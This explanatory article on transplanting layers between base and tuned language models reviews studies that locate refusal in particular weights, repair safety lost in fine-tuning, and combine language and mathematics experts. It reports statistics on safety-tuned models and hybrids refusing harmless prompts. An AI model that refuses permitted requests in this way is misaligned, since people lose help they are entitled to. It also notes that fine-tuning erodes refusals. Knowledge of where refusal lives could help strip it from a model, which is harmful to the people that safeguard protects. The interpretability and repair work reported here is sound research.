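# Transplanting layers from a tuned language model into its base model

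## What a layer transplant is and what it can show

Developers build a conversational language model in two phases. They first pretrain a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The developers then tune it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and often continuing with stages that reward the answers people prefer. The tuned and base models have the same architecture, with the same number of layers and matrices of the same shapes, and differ only in their weights, the numbers in those matrices.

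Since the shapes match, a researcher can copy parts of the tuned model into the base model and run the combination. The model that supplies the parts is the donor, the model that receives them is the recipient, and the combination is a hybrid. Suppose a base model answers a request for bomb-making instructions, but refuses it once layers 8 to 11 come from the tuned model. Those four layers then carry something that tuning added and that the rest of the base model can use. The transplant alone is not enough evidence that refusal is located in those layers, because of how the layers of a language model pass information to one another.

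### The residual stream

Most of this work relies on a description of the network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through the layers in order. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream, and its update at layer l is

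h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

where h_(l-1) is the stream that arrives at the layer and f_l is whatever the layer computes. Every token position has its own stream, and f_l can draw on earlier positions as well as the current one. After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the vector, and a matrix called the output head converts it into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

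A layer has two parts, so f_l happens in two steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write them as

a_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

h_l = a_l + MLP_l(Norm(a_l))

The attention part (Attn) moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part adds its own output to the stream, so an experimenter can transplant a layer's MLP without its attention.

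In this equation, layers exchange information only through the stream, so a transplanted layer can work in a new model as long as it can use what the stream contains there. But f_l depends on its input, so the same weights will add something different to the stream when the layers before them change.

### Three operations

A weight transplant overwrites chosen weights of the recipient with the donor's and leaves the rest unchanged. The hybrid is an ordinary model that can generate text of any length. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplant a run of layers, moving four attention matrices per layer (query, key, value and output), three MLP matrices (gate, up and down), or both sets. They keep the recipient's embedding table, final normalization and output head. Sun and colleagues transplant single attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a head,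 they move only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their keys and values. "Transplanting attention" can therefore mean moving different weights in different papers.

Stitching joins two models at one depth, the cut. The experimenter runs the prompt through the embedding and lower layers of one model, takes the residual stream at every position, and feeds it unchanged into the next layer of the other model, which finishes the computation. The layers from the cut to the end of the network form the late stack. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) follows the usual arrangement, in which the embedding comes from the lower model and the final normalization and output head come from the upper model. A stitched hybrid with a tuned late stack is therefore equivalent to a weight transplant of those layers plus the tuned model's final normalization and output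 head, which might account for some of the effect. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) controls for this by giving every hybrid the same final normalization and output head, first the tuned model's and then, as a check, the base model's. The study's main quantity averaged 1.680 logits with the tuned model's and 1.704 with the base model's, so the output head explains almost none of it.

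Caching can also introduce an error. To save time, language models store the attention keys and values they have computed for earlier tokens. If a hybrid reuses this cache from one of its parents, its late stack attends to keys and values that the hybrid never computed. Zhou avoids this by discarding the cache and recomputing the whole sequence for every combination.

Activation patching across models leaves all weights where they are. The experimenter

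1. runs the donor on a prompt and stores its internal states at a chosen layer,
2. runs the recipient on the same prompt up to that layer,
3. overwrites the recipient's states with the stored ones, at some or all token positions,
4. lets the recipient finish with its own remaining layers, final normalization and output head.

Activation patching comes from work on single models, where the prompt changes and the model stays fixed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of storing states from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer moves from Rome to Paris. Across models, the prompt stays fixed and the weights differ. The recipient's embedding still feeds every position that the experimenter has not overwritten, so patching can target chosen positions, which the other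 two operations cannot do. Laubrock, for instance, replaces the states only at the tokens of a text the model has to judge, or only at the question that follows it, and can therefore locate a change by its position in the prompt as well as by layer. If the patch covers the full residual stream at all positions, nothing from the recipient's layers below the patch remains, and the operation becomes stitching.

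### Why a tuned layer runs in its base at all

The architecture does not determine which direction in the residual stream represents which information. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models that learned the same things from separate starting points could therefore store them along quite different directions, and the stream of one would then be noise to a layer from the other. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* later found that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributed this to the way the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm, scales its steps in each dimension. But this does not determine which coordinate carries which information, and joining separately trained models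 generally requires a learned map between the two.

A tuned model avoids the problem because its training started from the base model's weights. It therefore started with the base model's coordinates, and there was no particular reason for training to change them. Laubrock uses this to justify stitching without an adapter.

Zhou has the most direct test of whether tuning left the coordinates unchanged. Using half of the prompts, Zhou computes the rotation that best aligns the tuned model's states with the base model's, then applies it to the hybrids on the other half. Zhou measures how much more a tuned late stack achieves when tuned rather than base layers feed it. Averaged over five model families, this difference was 1.609 logits without the correction and 1.615 with it. If tuning had rotated the whole stream, reversing the rotation should have changed this figure. The test does not rule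 out distortions that no single rotation could correct. Laubrock instead uses centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for two sets of activations, but that score ignores rotation by design, so it cannot detect the kind of mismatch that would harm a transplant. Laubrock's measurements of how well each stitched model predicts ordinary text are better evidence.

Two models can share coordinates but hold different content in them. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model from Google, with its instruction-tuned version. They fed both models the same set of texts and recorded the state at the last token after every layer. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the closest states in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. On web text,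 the base and tuned models agreed at corresponding depths throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions, they agreed much less in the later layers.

This comparison covers one pair of models, and its measure, like Laubrock's, is unaffected by rotation. Unrelated models also score well on it. In the paper's opening example, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a layer of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about one in two hundred. A high score therefore doesn't prove that two models share coordinates. The comparison does suggest that compatibility, the degree to which one model's layers can use the stream another model has written, varies with the prompt. A late tuned layer in a base model receives roughly the input it would have had in the tuned model when the prompt is a news article, but not when it is an instruction,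 which is the case that matters for most transplants.

The result also doesn't show where the weights changed. Differences accumulate in the residual stream, and a small change in an early layer may become visible only when later layers act on it. Wolfram and Schein suggest that either later layers perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or the developers trained only the later layers. Moving weights can at least begin to distinguish these explanations, which comparing activations cannot do.

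### Sufficient, needed, and neither

A transplant can go in two directions. If tuned parts go into the base model and the behaviour appears, those parts are sufficient for it. If base parts go into the tuned model and the behaviour disappears, the tuned parts they replaced were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda draw the same distinction for patching within one model, and they stress that a part can pass either test and fail the other.

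A transplant can show only that the layers are sufficient in that recipient. The base model can already parse the request, represent the concept of a bomb and write a grammatical sentence, and the transplanted layers depend on these abilities. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between the two prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, a transplant between a base model and its tuned version finds only what differs between them, and much of the mechanism behind refusal may be common to both.

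Showing that a component is necessary for a behavior also doesn't show that the behavior originates there. Sun and colleagues studied how Llama-3.2-3B follows an instruction to answer in capital letters, and used activation patching to rank attention heads by importance. Knocking out a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues interpreted the heads as junctions that the signal must pass through but does not originate in. When they ranked components by weight transplant instead, the top ones were mostly MLP neurons in much earlier layers, which did well on both the knockout and restoration tests.

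Activation patching needs particular care here because a stored state carries the effects of everything the donor's earlier layers did. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognizes the pair. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to recognize the pair, because the copied output already reflects what the head did.

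### A toy example

Take a model with two layers. Layer 1 detects harmful requests and writes a flag into the stream. Layer 2 multiplies the flag by a factor of its own, and the product is the refusal score. For some harmful request, the base model's layer 1 writes 0.2 and the tuned model's writes 1.0. The base model's layer 2 multiplies by 0.5, the tuned model's by 3.0. Two layers from two models allow four combinations:

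| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| base (0.2) | base (0.5) | 0.1 |
| tuned (1.0) | base (0.5) | 0.5 |
| base (0.2) | tuned (3.0) | 0.6 |
| tuned (1.0) | tuned (3.0) | 3.0 |

Transplanting only layer 1 into the base model gains 0.4, and transplanting only layer 2 gains 0.5. Transplanting both gains 2.9, more than three times the sum of the separate gains. The surplus of 2.0 is the product of the two changes, 0.8 in the flag times 2.5 in the factor, so it can't be credited to either layer alone. Any division of it depends on the order of the transplants. Layer 2 appears to contribute 2.5 if it goes in after layer 1, but only 0.5 if it goes in first.

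In the reverse direction, putting the base model's layer 1 into the tuned model lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.6, and putting in its layer 2 lowers it to 0.5. Each layer now looks responsible for more than 80 percent of the difference, compared with less than 20 percent in the first direction. Both results are correct, but the first direction measures how much a tuned layer adds to the base model, and the second measures how much the tuned model loses without it. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1, then neither tuned layer is sufficient for refusal and both are needed.

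Activation patching gives yet another result for the same layer. Copying the tuned layer 2's weights into the base model gives a score of 0.6, but copying its output gives 3.0, which is full recovery, because that output already reflects the tuned flag.

With the threshold, the toy model is an AND gate, meaning that its output needs both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how this misleads a search that restores one component at a time. Restoring the first component has no visible effect, so the search discards it even though it is essential. The toy model would instead be an OR gate if either tuned layer could produce a score of 3.0 without the other. Each layer would then be sufficient, but removing either one would change nothing, so a test for necessity alone would miss both. Backup attention heads in real models, which take over when another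 head fails, behave somewhat like this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup makes up about 70 percent of the lost effect. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the difference between the gates to identify them, assigning a connection to an AND gate if it shows up only when components are broken and to an OR gate if it shows up only when they are restored.

Full-size models behave less regularly than either gate. Zhou ran the same four combinations on released models and found a surplus like the toy model's in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Zong and colleagues added tuned MLP blocks to a base model one at a time, each time choosing the block that helped most. In five of six such sequences, at least one added block reduced refusal. This cannot happen in the toy model, where every added tuned layer raises the score because both tuned values are larger than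 the base values they replace.

### Controls to look for

The first thing to check in a transplant experiment is whether it went in both directions. An experiment that only inserts tuned layers into the base model will miss parts that only have an effect together (an AND arrangement), and one that only removes tuned layers from the tuned model will miss redundant parts.

A second control is the self-transplant, in which donor and recipient are the same model. If the procedure changes anything, the code has a fault. Zhou reports that patching a model's own state back into it reproduces its logits exactly. Laubrock tests stitching at its extremes, with the cut below the first layer or above the last, where the hybrid should behave almost like one of its parents. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's d', a measure of how well a model's answers separate two classes of text, was within 0.05 of that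 parent's. The largest gap was 0.12.

Experimenters also need to check whether the hybrid can still write. If a damaged model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish, a careless scoring rule will count the answer as safe. Laubrock measures perplexity, the standard index of how badly a model predicts text, for each stitched model on 40 texts. Zong and colleagues inspected every answer by hand and counted only explicit rejections as refusals. Even if a hybrid writes good sentences, its layers may receive combinations of states that neither parent model would ever produce, and Zhou cautions that such runs are not natural trajectories of a deployed model.

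The last control is a task that the transplant should not affect. Ideally both parent models do it equally well, so that any loss in the hybrid must come from joining their layers. Laubrock uses true and false statements about miscellaneous facts, which the base and SFT models judged alike. For refusal, harmless requests serve a related purpose, because a hybrid that refuses everything does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Zong and colleagues moved all the MLP weights of one safety-tuned model into its base, the hybrid refused up to 27 of 30 harmful prompts, depending on the benchmark, and also 11 of 30 harmless ones.

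## Refusal of harmful requests: moving aligned weights into an unaligned model

Zong and colleagues tested which weights carry refusal from a safety-tuned model into its base model. They built hybrids, ranging from one that received every MLP matrix to some that received only a single layer's MLP, and counted how often each refused. They conclude that refusal lies mostly in the MLP weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11. The evidence for the MLP weights is good, but the evidence for layers 8 to 11 is much weaker because it depends on differences of one or two prompts.

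### The RealSafe pair and the Llama pair

In the RealSafe pair, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both with 28 layers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*RealSafe-R1*, 2025) made the donor by fine-tuning the recipient for one pass over a set of refusals written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful prompts and told it to refuse wherever it found a clear risk. They kept only the explicit refusals, about 10,000 to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

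The recipient is a distilled model, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. Zong and colleagues call it a base model, but strictly speaking it isn't one. Even before the transplant, it can answer questions and refuses some harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The recipient fully refused 35.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and the donor 98.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often mentions the risks of a request in its reasoning and then complies anyway. If the distilled model inherited this behavior, it already recognizes many harmful requests, and the transplanted weights only have to make it refuse them. A model that had only been pretrained would be a harder test of the transplant.

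The Llama pair has a different problem, which is that the donor may not have been tuned from the recipient. Zong and colleagues say that the donor, a 32-layer model called saferlhf_ultra_sft, was made by further training the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B on safety data. Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), a hosting company's page for the model, gives the same starting point. But Zong and colleagues call the recipient only "Llama-3.1-8B", which is Meta's name for the pretrained checkpoint. The instruction-tuned one has "Instruct" in its name.

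Read literally, the paper describes a recipient that is a true base model but isn't the model that the donor's safety training started from. The two differ by all of Meta's instruction tuning as well as the later safety tuning, so a refusal in the hybrid could come from either. If the recipient was instead the instruct model, the pair is only one stage of training apart, but Meta had already taught that model to refuse, and the prompts on which it still complied would be an unusual sample. The paper doesn't settle which reading is right. Either way, neither pair shows what happens when safety tuning alone separates a donor from a pretrained base.

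### What the counts measure

Zong and colleagues took harmful prompts from three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. For each pair of models, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts per benchmark that the donor refused and the recipient answered. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest also match harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. To measure over-refusal, they kept the harmless prompts from these two benchmarks that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They scored responses by hand and did not count vague or useless answers as refusals.

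The filter sets the recipient's score at 0 and the donor's at 30, so a hybrid that refuses 19 of the 30 prompts has recovered about 63 percent of the difference between them. This percentage isn't the hybrid's refusal rate on unfiltered prompts. On XSTest, a hybrid that recovered 63 percent of the gap between the recipient's 35.5 percent and the donor's 98.0 percent would refuse about 75 percent of the unsafe prompts, assuming it kept every refusal the recipient already made. The filtered prompts can't test this assumption because they exclude every prompt that both the donor and the recipient refused, so a transplant that damaged the recipient's existing refusals would score no worse on them.

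Some of the refusals may also be due to chance. The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes word choice partly random, so the same model can comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time. The filter selected prompts on which the recipient happened to comply, and the recipient would probably refuse a few of them on a second run, even without a transplant. The hybrids also had room for 2,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 during filtering, which gives a model that reasons at length more opportunity to refuse. The results include no second run of the unmodified recipient, so we don't know how many refusals would have occurred without the transplant.

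### Attention, MLP and the two halves of the network

The broadest hybrids received all the attention weights, all the MLP weights, or both kinds from either five neighbouring layers or half the network. They refused the following numbers of harmful prompts out of 30.

| Transplanted weights | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
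|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

With 30 prompts, each count gives only a rough estimate. A count of 18 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75 percent, and even a count of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11 percent. The MLP hybrid still has a clear advantage over the attention hybrid, since their intervals do not overlap in five of the six comparisons. On TwinPrompt in the RealSafe pair, for example, the interval is 46 to 78 percent for the MLP hybrid and 7 to 34 percent for the attention hybrid. The exception is SGXSTest in the Llama pair, where the counts are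 4 for MLP and 0 for attention.

Zong and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful prompts, which they assembled from lists of actions and opening phrases and filtered in the same way. The MLP hybrid refused 61 prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. But the MLP matrices in these models hold several times as many weights as the attention matrices, so the MLP hybrid also received a much larger share of the donor's weights. The comparison therefore shows that the MLP weights contribute more to refusal in total, but not that an individual MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

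The two counts add up to 69 of the 100 prompts that the donor refused. Refusing the other 31 probably requires the donor's attention and MLP weights together, or its embedding table, final normalization and output head, which no hybrid received.

The results on the 100 prompts also suggest how often the recipient refuses by chance. The hybrids with the first five, middle five and last five layers each refused 8 prompts, as did the attention hybrid. This is probably because the unmodified recipient would refuse about 8 of these prompts on a second attempt and these transplants add little or nothing, since four such different transplants are unlikely to add exactly the same number of refusals.

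The evidence on depth is less consistent than the evidence on MLP weights. In the Llama pair, transplanting the first half of the network produces 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while transplanting the second half produces none on either. But transplanting groups of five layers also produces almost none, so refusal in this pair depends on many tuned layers in the first half acting together. Because the first half alone produces refusals, the recipient's own upper layers must be able to turn these layers' output into a refusal.

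In the RealSafe pair, the second half does at least as well as the first on all three benchmarks, and much better on the 100 prompts, with 44 refusals against 24. Layers 8 to 11 are in the first half of both models, so this result doesn't fit well with the claim that refusal is concentrated in those layers.

### The greedy search

That claim comes from hybrids that received only MLP weights, in blocks of four layers: layers 0 to 3 are Block 1, layers 4 to 7 are Block 2, and so on. The RealSafe pair has seven blocks and the Llama pair eight. To find out how blocks combine, Zong and colleagues used a greedy search, separately for each pair and benchmark:

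1. Start with the unmodified recipient.
2. For each block not yet transplanted, build a hybrid that adds this block to the ones already chosen, and count its refusals.
3. Keep the block that gives the most refusals. If several tie, keep the one that gives more answers that are safe without being explicit refusals.
4. Repeat until every block is in place.

With seven blocks, this search requires testing 28 hybrids instead of all 127 combinations. Because it adds one block at a time, it can miss blocks that only work together.

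All six searches selected Block 3 (layers 8 to 11) first, but this is limited evidence because the first step of a greedy search only picks the best single block, and the differences between single blocks were tiny. Block 3 led by one refusal in four searches and was selected on the tie-break in the other two. In the RealSafe pair, it gave 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, compared with 6 for Block 4, and 10 on AdvBench, compared with 9 for Block 5. On SGXSTest, it tied with four other blocks at 3. In the Llama pair, it led by 2 to 1 on TwinPrompt and 1 to 0 on AdvBench, and no block produced any refusals on SGXSTest.

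Block 3 may well be slightly better than the others. If all blocks were equally good, the same block would win all four of the untied contests only about twice in a thousand times. On the 100 prompts, Block 3 again came first, with 13 refusals, followed by Block 6 with 11 and Block 2 with 8. But all seven blocks together gave 61, so most of the refusal that the MLP weights carry must come from elsewhere. Block 3 also lies slightly below the middle of the network, starting about a quarter of the way up and ending about two fifths of the way up.

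Zong and colleagues also tested layers from Block 3 individually and in combination, for the RealSafe pair only. Layer 8 alone gave 3, 5 and 6 refusals on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, the highest count for any single layer on each benchmark, but again by only one prompt. Combining layers gave erratic results. Layers 8 and 10 together matched the whole block on TwinPrompt, with 7 refusals, but gave none on SGXSTest. Layers 8 and 9 together did worse than layer 8 alone on all three benchmarks. Zong and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and with counts this small it is hard to tell an interaction between layers from noise.

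The next table gives the number of refusals after each step of the search. Each count is out of 30 prompts, except the last, which is out of 100.

| Search | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | |
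| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| RealSafe, 100 prompts | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | |

Refusals fall at some step in every row except the Llama pair on AdvBench. Since the search always adds the best remaining block, a fall means that none of the remaining blocks would have helped. Zong and colleagues infer that aligned blocks can interfere with each other, and that six well-chosen blocks can be better than all of them. But most of the falls are by only one prompt. The two larger falls, from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4, came right after the search had picked the highest of several noisy counts, which tends to be high partly by luck. On the 100 prompts, the final fall, from 64 to 61, is well within the range of chance.

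Another experiment in the same paper happens to measure the noise directly. The experimenters rebuilt the hybrids in the order that each of the three searches had found, and at every step counted refusals on 30 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In the RealSafe pair, hybrids built in the AdvBench order usually refused more of these prompts than those built in the SGXSTest order. The paper presents this as a trade-off, in which the benchmark used for the search determines how aggressively refusal transfers. But all three orders end with the same hybrid, which contains all seven blocks, and its counts were 3, 3 and 6. The AdvBench and SGXSTest orders also start with the same two blocks, yet the counts were 1 and 0 after the first block, and 2 and 1 after the second. The order of the search can't explain a difference between identical hybrids,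 so it must come from randomness in the answers or in the scoring. Differences of up to three prompts in 30 therefore mean little, and most of the falls in the table are no larger than that.

The Llama pair gives better evidence that the blocks' effects are not additive, because its blocks reinforce each other. Transplanted one at a time, the eight blocks give a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, none on SGXSTest and 1 on AdvBench. Together they give 21, 4 and 17, which resembles the surplus in the toy example. Block 6 produces no refusals on TwinPrompt by itself, but adding it as the last block in the search raises the count from 12 to 21. On SGXSTest, adding the same block coincides with the fall from 8 to 4. Block 6's effect depends on which other tuned blocks are present and possibly on the kind of prompt, so a single number for its importance wouldn't mean much.

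### Refusing too much

In the RealSafe pair, transplants that make the model refuse more harmful prompts also make it refuse more harmless ones. As the TwinPrompt search adds blocks, refusals of harmless prompts rise from 0 to 11 out of 30. The hybrid with all the MLP weights refuses 8 of 30 harmless prompts from SGXSTest and 33 of the 100 in the larger set. The other broad transplants refuse at most 7 of those 100, but they also refuse far fewer harmful prompts.

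Most of this comes from the donor. In the XSTest results of Zhang and colleagues, RealSafe-R1-7B fully refused 88.8 percent of the safe prompts, compared with 8.4 percent for its recipient. The 32-billion-parameter version of RealSafe refused only 18.8 percent. A donor that refuses nearly everything near a sensitive topic can't supply weights that separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well. The hybrid is better than its donor in one respect, since it keeps a larger share of the donor's correct refusals (61 of 100) than of its mistaken ones (33 of 100).

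Zong and colleagues found no over-refusal on TwinPrompt with any broad transplant in the Llama pair, and they suggest that the signal from this donor may be more selective. But only five harmless TwinPrompt prompts passed the filter for this pair, and 0 refusals out of 5 is consistent with a true rate of more than 40 percent. On SGXSTest, the hybrid with all the MLP weights was not selective, refusing 3 of 18 harmless prompts (17 percent) and 4 of 30 harmful ones (13 percent). OR-Bench gives the claim a little support, since the Llama hybrids mostly refused none or one of its 30 prompts until the last block was transplanted. But they also refused fewer harmful prompts at most stages of the search, so a low overall refusal rate could explain this result.

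### Repairing refusal layer by layer

Related work puts safety-tuned weights back into a model after later training has weakened its refusals. Even training with no malicious purpose can weaken them. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, and the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful on the DirectHarm safety benchmark rose from 11.3 to 28.3 percent.

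They used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to chosen matrices, in this case the query and value matrices of the attention parts. They also trained a second set of corrections, on examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. Their repair then goes through the matrices one by one. For each, it takes the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of its unaligned base,

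V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and uses it to build a projection C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, which picks out the directions in which alignment had changed that matrix. The repair compares the mathematics correction ΔW_f with its projection C ΔW_f. If the cosine similarity of the two falls below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the correction departs too far from those directions, and the method replaces it with a mixture

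α ΔW_f + (1 − α) ΔW_s

where ΔW_s is the safety correction for the same matrix. Corrections above the threshold stay as they are. The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, so most of each mixture is still the mathematics correction.

This reduced harmful answers to 8.8 percent, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same (78.2 percent before and 78.5 after). Djuhera and colleagues count each query or value matrix as a separate "LoRA layer", so a 32-layer Llama model has 64 and a 28-layer Qwen model has 56. At the best settings, the method mixed safety corrections into 28 or 29 of Llama's LoRA layers and 34 of Qwen's. Mixing them into as few as eight LoRA layers also reduced harmful answers substantially.

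So a partial repair can work, which fits the idea that some parts of the network matter more for refusal than others. But the paper doesn't report the depths of the selected matrices, so it neither supports nor contradicts the special role of layers 8 to 11. It also doesn't test the same number of randomly chosen matrices, which might have worked nearly as well. It does compare its rule with selecting matrices by the Euclidean distance between the weights, which left harmful answers at 17.4 percent and cut mathematics accuracy to 42.1 percent. The distance a layer's weights have moved is therefore a poor guide to whether safety has suffered there.

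The repair restored safe answers by changing only attention matrices, because those were the only ones that either round of training had changed. With 1,000 safety examples, training only the query and value matrices reduced harmful answers on DirectHarm from 11.3 to 6.3 percent. These models could already refuse, so the training strengthened that behaviour rather than creating it. Still, changes to attention weights can evidently increase refusal a good deal when all other weights are frozen. The dominance of the MLP weights in the transplants by Zong and colleagues may therefore partly reflect which matrices the donors' training happened to change.

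Four-layer blocks may also be too coarse a unit. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that freezing certain safety-critical components helps a model stay safe through later fine-tuning, and they consider the neuron the basic unit of safety. Similarly, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found in activation experiments that about 5 percent of neurons were enough to restore over 90 percent of safety performance. If the relevant neurons are few and scattered over many layers, each block would contain some of them, and transplanting one block would work only slightly better than transplanting another.

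## Language and mathematics: combining layers from two fine-tuned models

The refusal experiments moved layers from one tuned model into a model that lacked the behaviour. A hybrid can also combine layers from two tuned models, which is useful when a developer wants a model with two skills but has only separate training data for each. For example, there are plenty of worked mathematics problems in English and a fair amount of general instruction data in Swahili, but hardly any mathematics problems in Swahili. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tuned one copy of a base model on English mathematics and another on general Swahili data. They then built a hybrid with the bottom and top layers of the Swahili model and the middle layers of the mathematics model.

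On average, the hybrids solved more problems in Swahili and Telugu than either tuned model. In Bengali they did about as well as the mathematics model, and in Japanese they did worse. The method works in some languages, but the original experiments provide little evidence about where language skill is located. A 2026 study of reasoning models provides better evidence.

### Two experts from one base model

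Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned all their models, which they call experts, from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 32 layers. They trained the mathematics experts on English word problems, and each language expert on translation, question answering and other general tasks in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics. Each training run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples. From many runs, they kept the three best mathematics experts and the three best experts for each language, which gave nine possible pairs per language.

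The models were tested on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated by humans into ten languages. One problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points means five problems. MGSM was also used to help select the experts, so it isn't a fully independent test.

The language training had modest effects. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent in Telugu and from 55.3 to 58.4 in Swahili, but only from 76.0 to 76.6 in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues consider their Japanese experts perhaps the weakest of the four groups.

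### Choosing the layers

To see where training had changed the model, Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the tuned ones and took the mean absolute change in each row of each matrix. They then mapped the share of rows in which this change exceeded a threshold. In the language experts, the attention matrices had changed most, especially in the first and last few layers. In the mathematics experts, the lower half of the network had hardly changed, while both attention and MLP matrices had changed in the upper half.

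The outer layers stand out less clearly in these maps than the method might suggest. In one Swahili expert, 68 percent of the rows of the attention value matrix in layer 0 exceeded the threshold, but so did 78 percent in layer 24, which the hybrid takes from the mathematics expert. In layers 2 to 4, which usually come from the language expert, the share was below 3 percent in every matrix. Most of the tuning the hybrid receives from this expert's bottom layers is therefore in layers 0 and 1.

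The experimenters also tried to reduce the mathematics experts' changes so that they would interfere less with the language experts' changes. Keeping only the largest changes didn't work, because the experts needed 70 to 80 percent of their changed parameters to retain their gains. Resetting whole layers worked much better. The mathematics experts kept their improved performance after the experimenters reset the first five and last two layers to their base values, so those layers could take the language expert's changes instead.

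This is unsurprising for the first five layers. In the one mathematics expert whose map the paper prints in the main text, no matrix in these layers has more than 6 percent of its rows above the threshold, so the reset removed little. The last two layers were among the most heavily changed in that expert, but resetting them also did no harm. The size of a weight change evidently does not reliably indicate its importance for mathematics, as was also true for safety in the repair experiments of Djuhera and colleagues.

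### Building the hybrid

The procedure goes through the parameters one at a time:

1. If the parameter belongs to one of the bottom b layers or the top u layers, copy it from the language expert.
2. If it belongs to a transition zone, of t_b layers above the bottom block or t_u layers below the top block, average the two experts' values.
3. If it belongs to any other layer, copy it from the mathematics expert.
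4. If it belongs to no layer, like the embedding table or the output head, average the two experts' values.

The averages have the form

θ_hybrid = (α_math θ_math + α_lang θ_lang) / (α_math + α_lang)

with either equal weights or weights that compensate for how far each expert has moved from the base model. The published pseudocode has a slip here. Its condition for the middle layers joins two tests with "or" where it needs "and", and as printed it would never create a transition zone.

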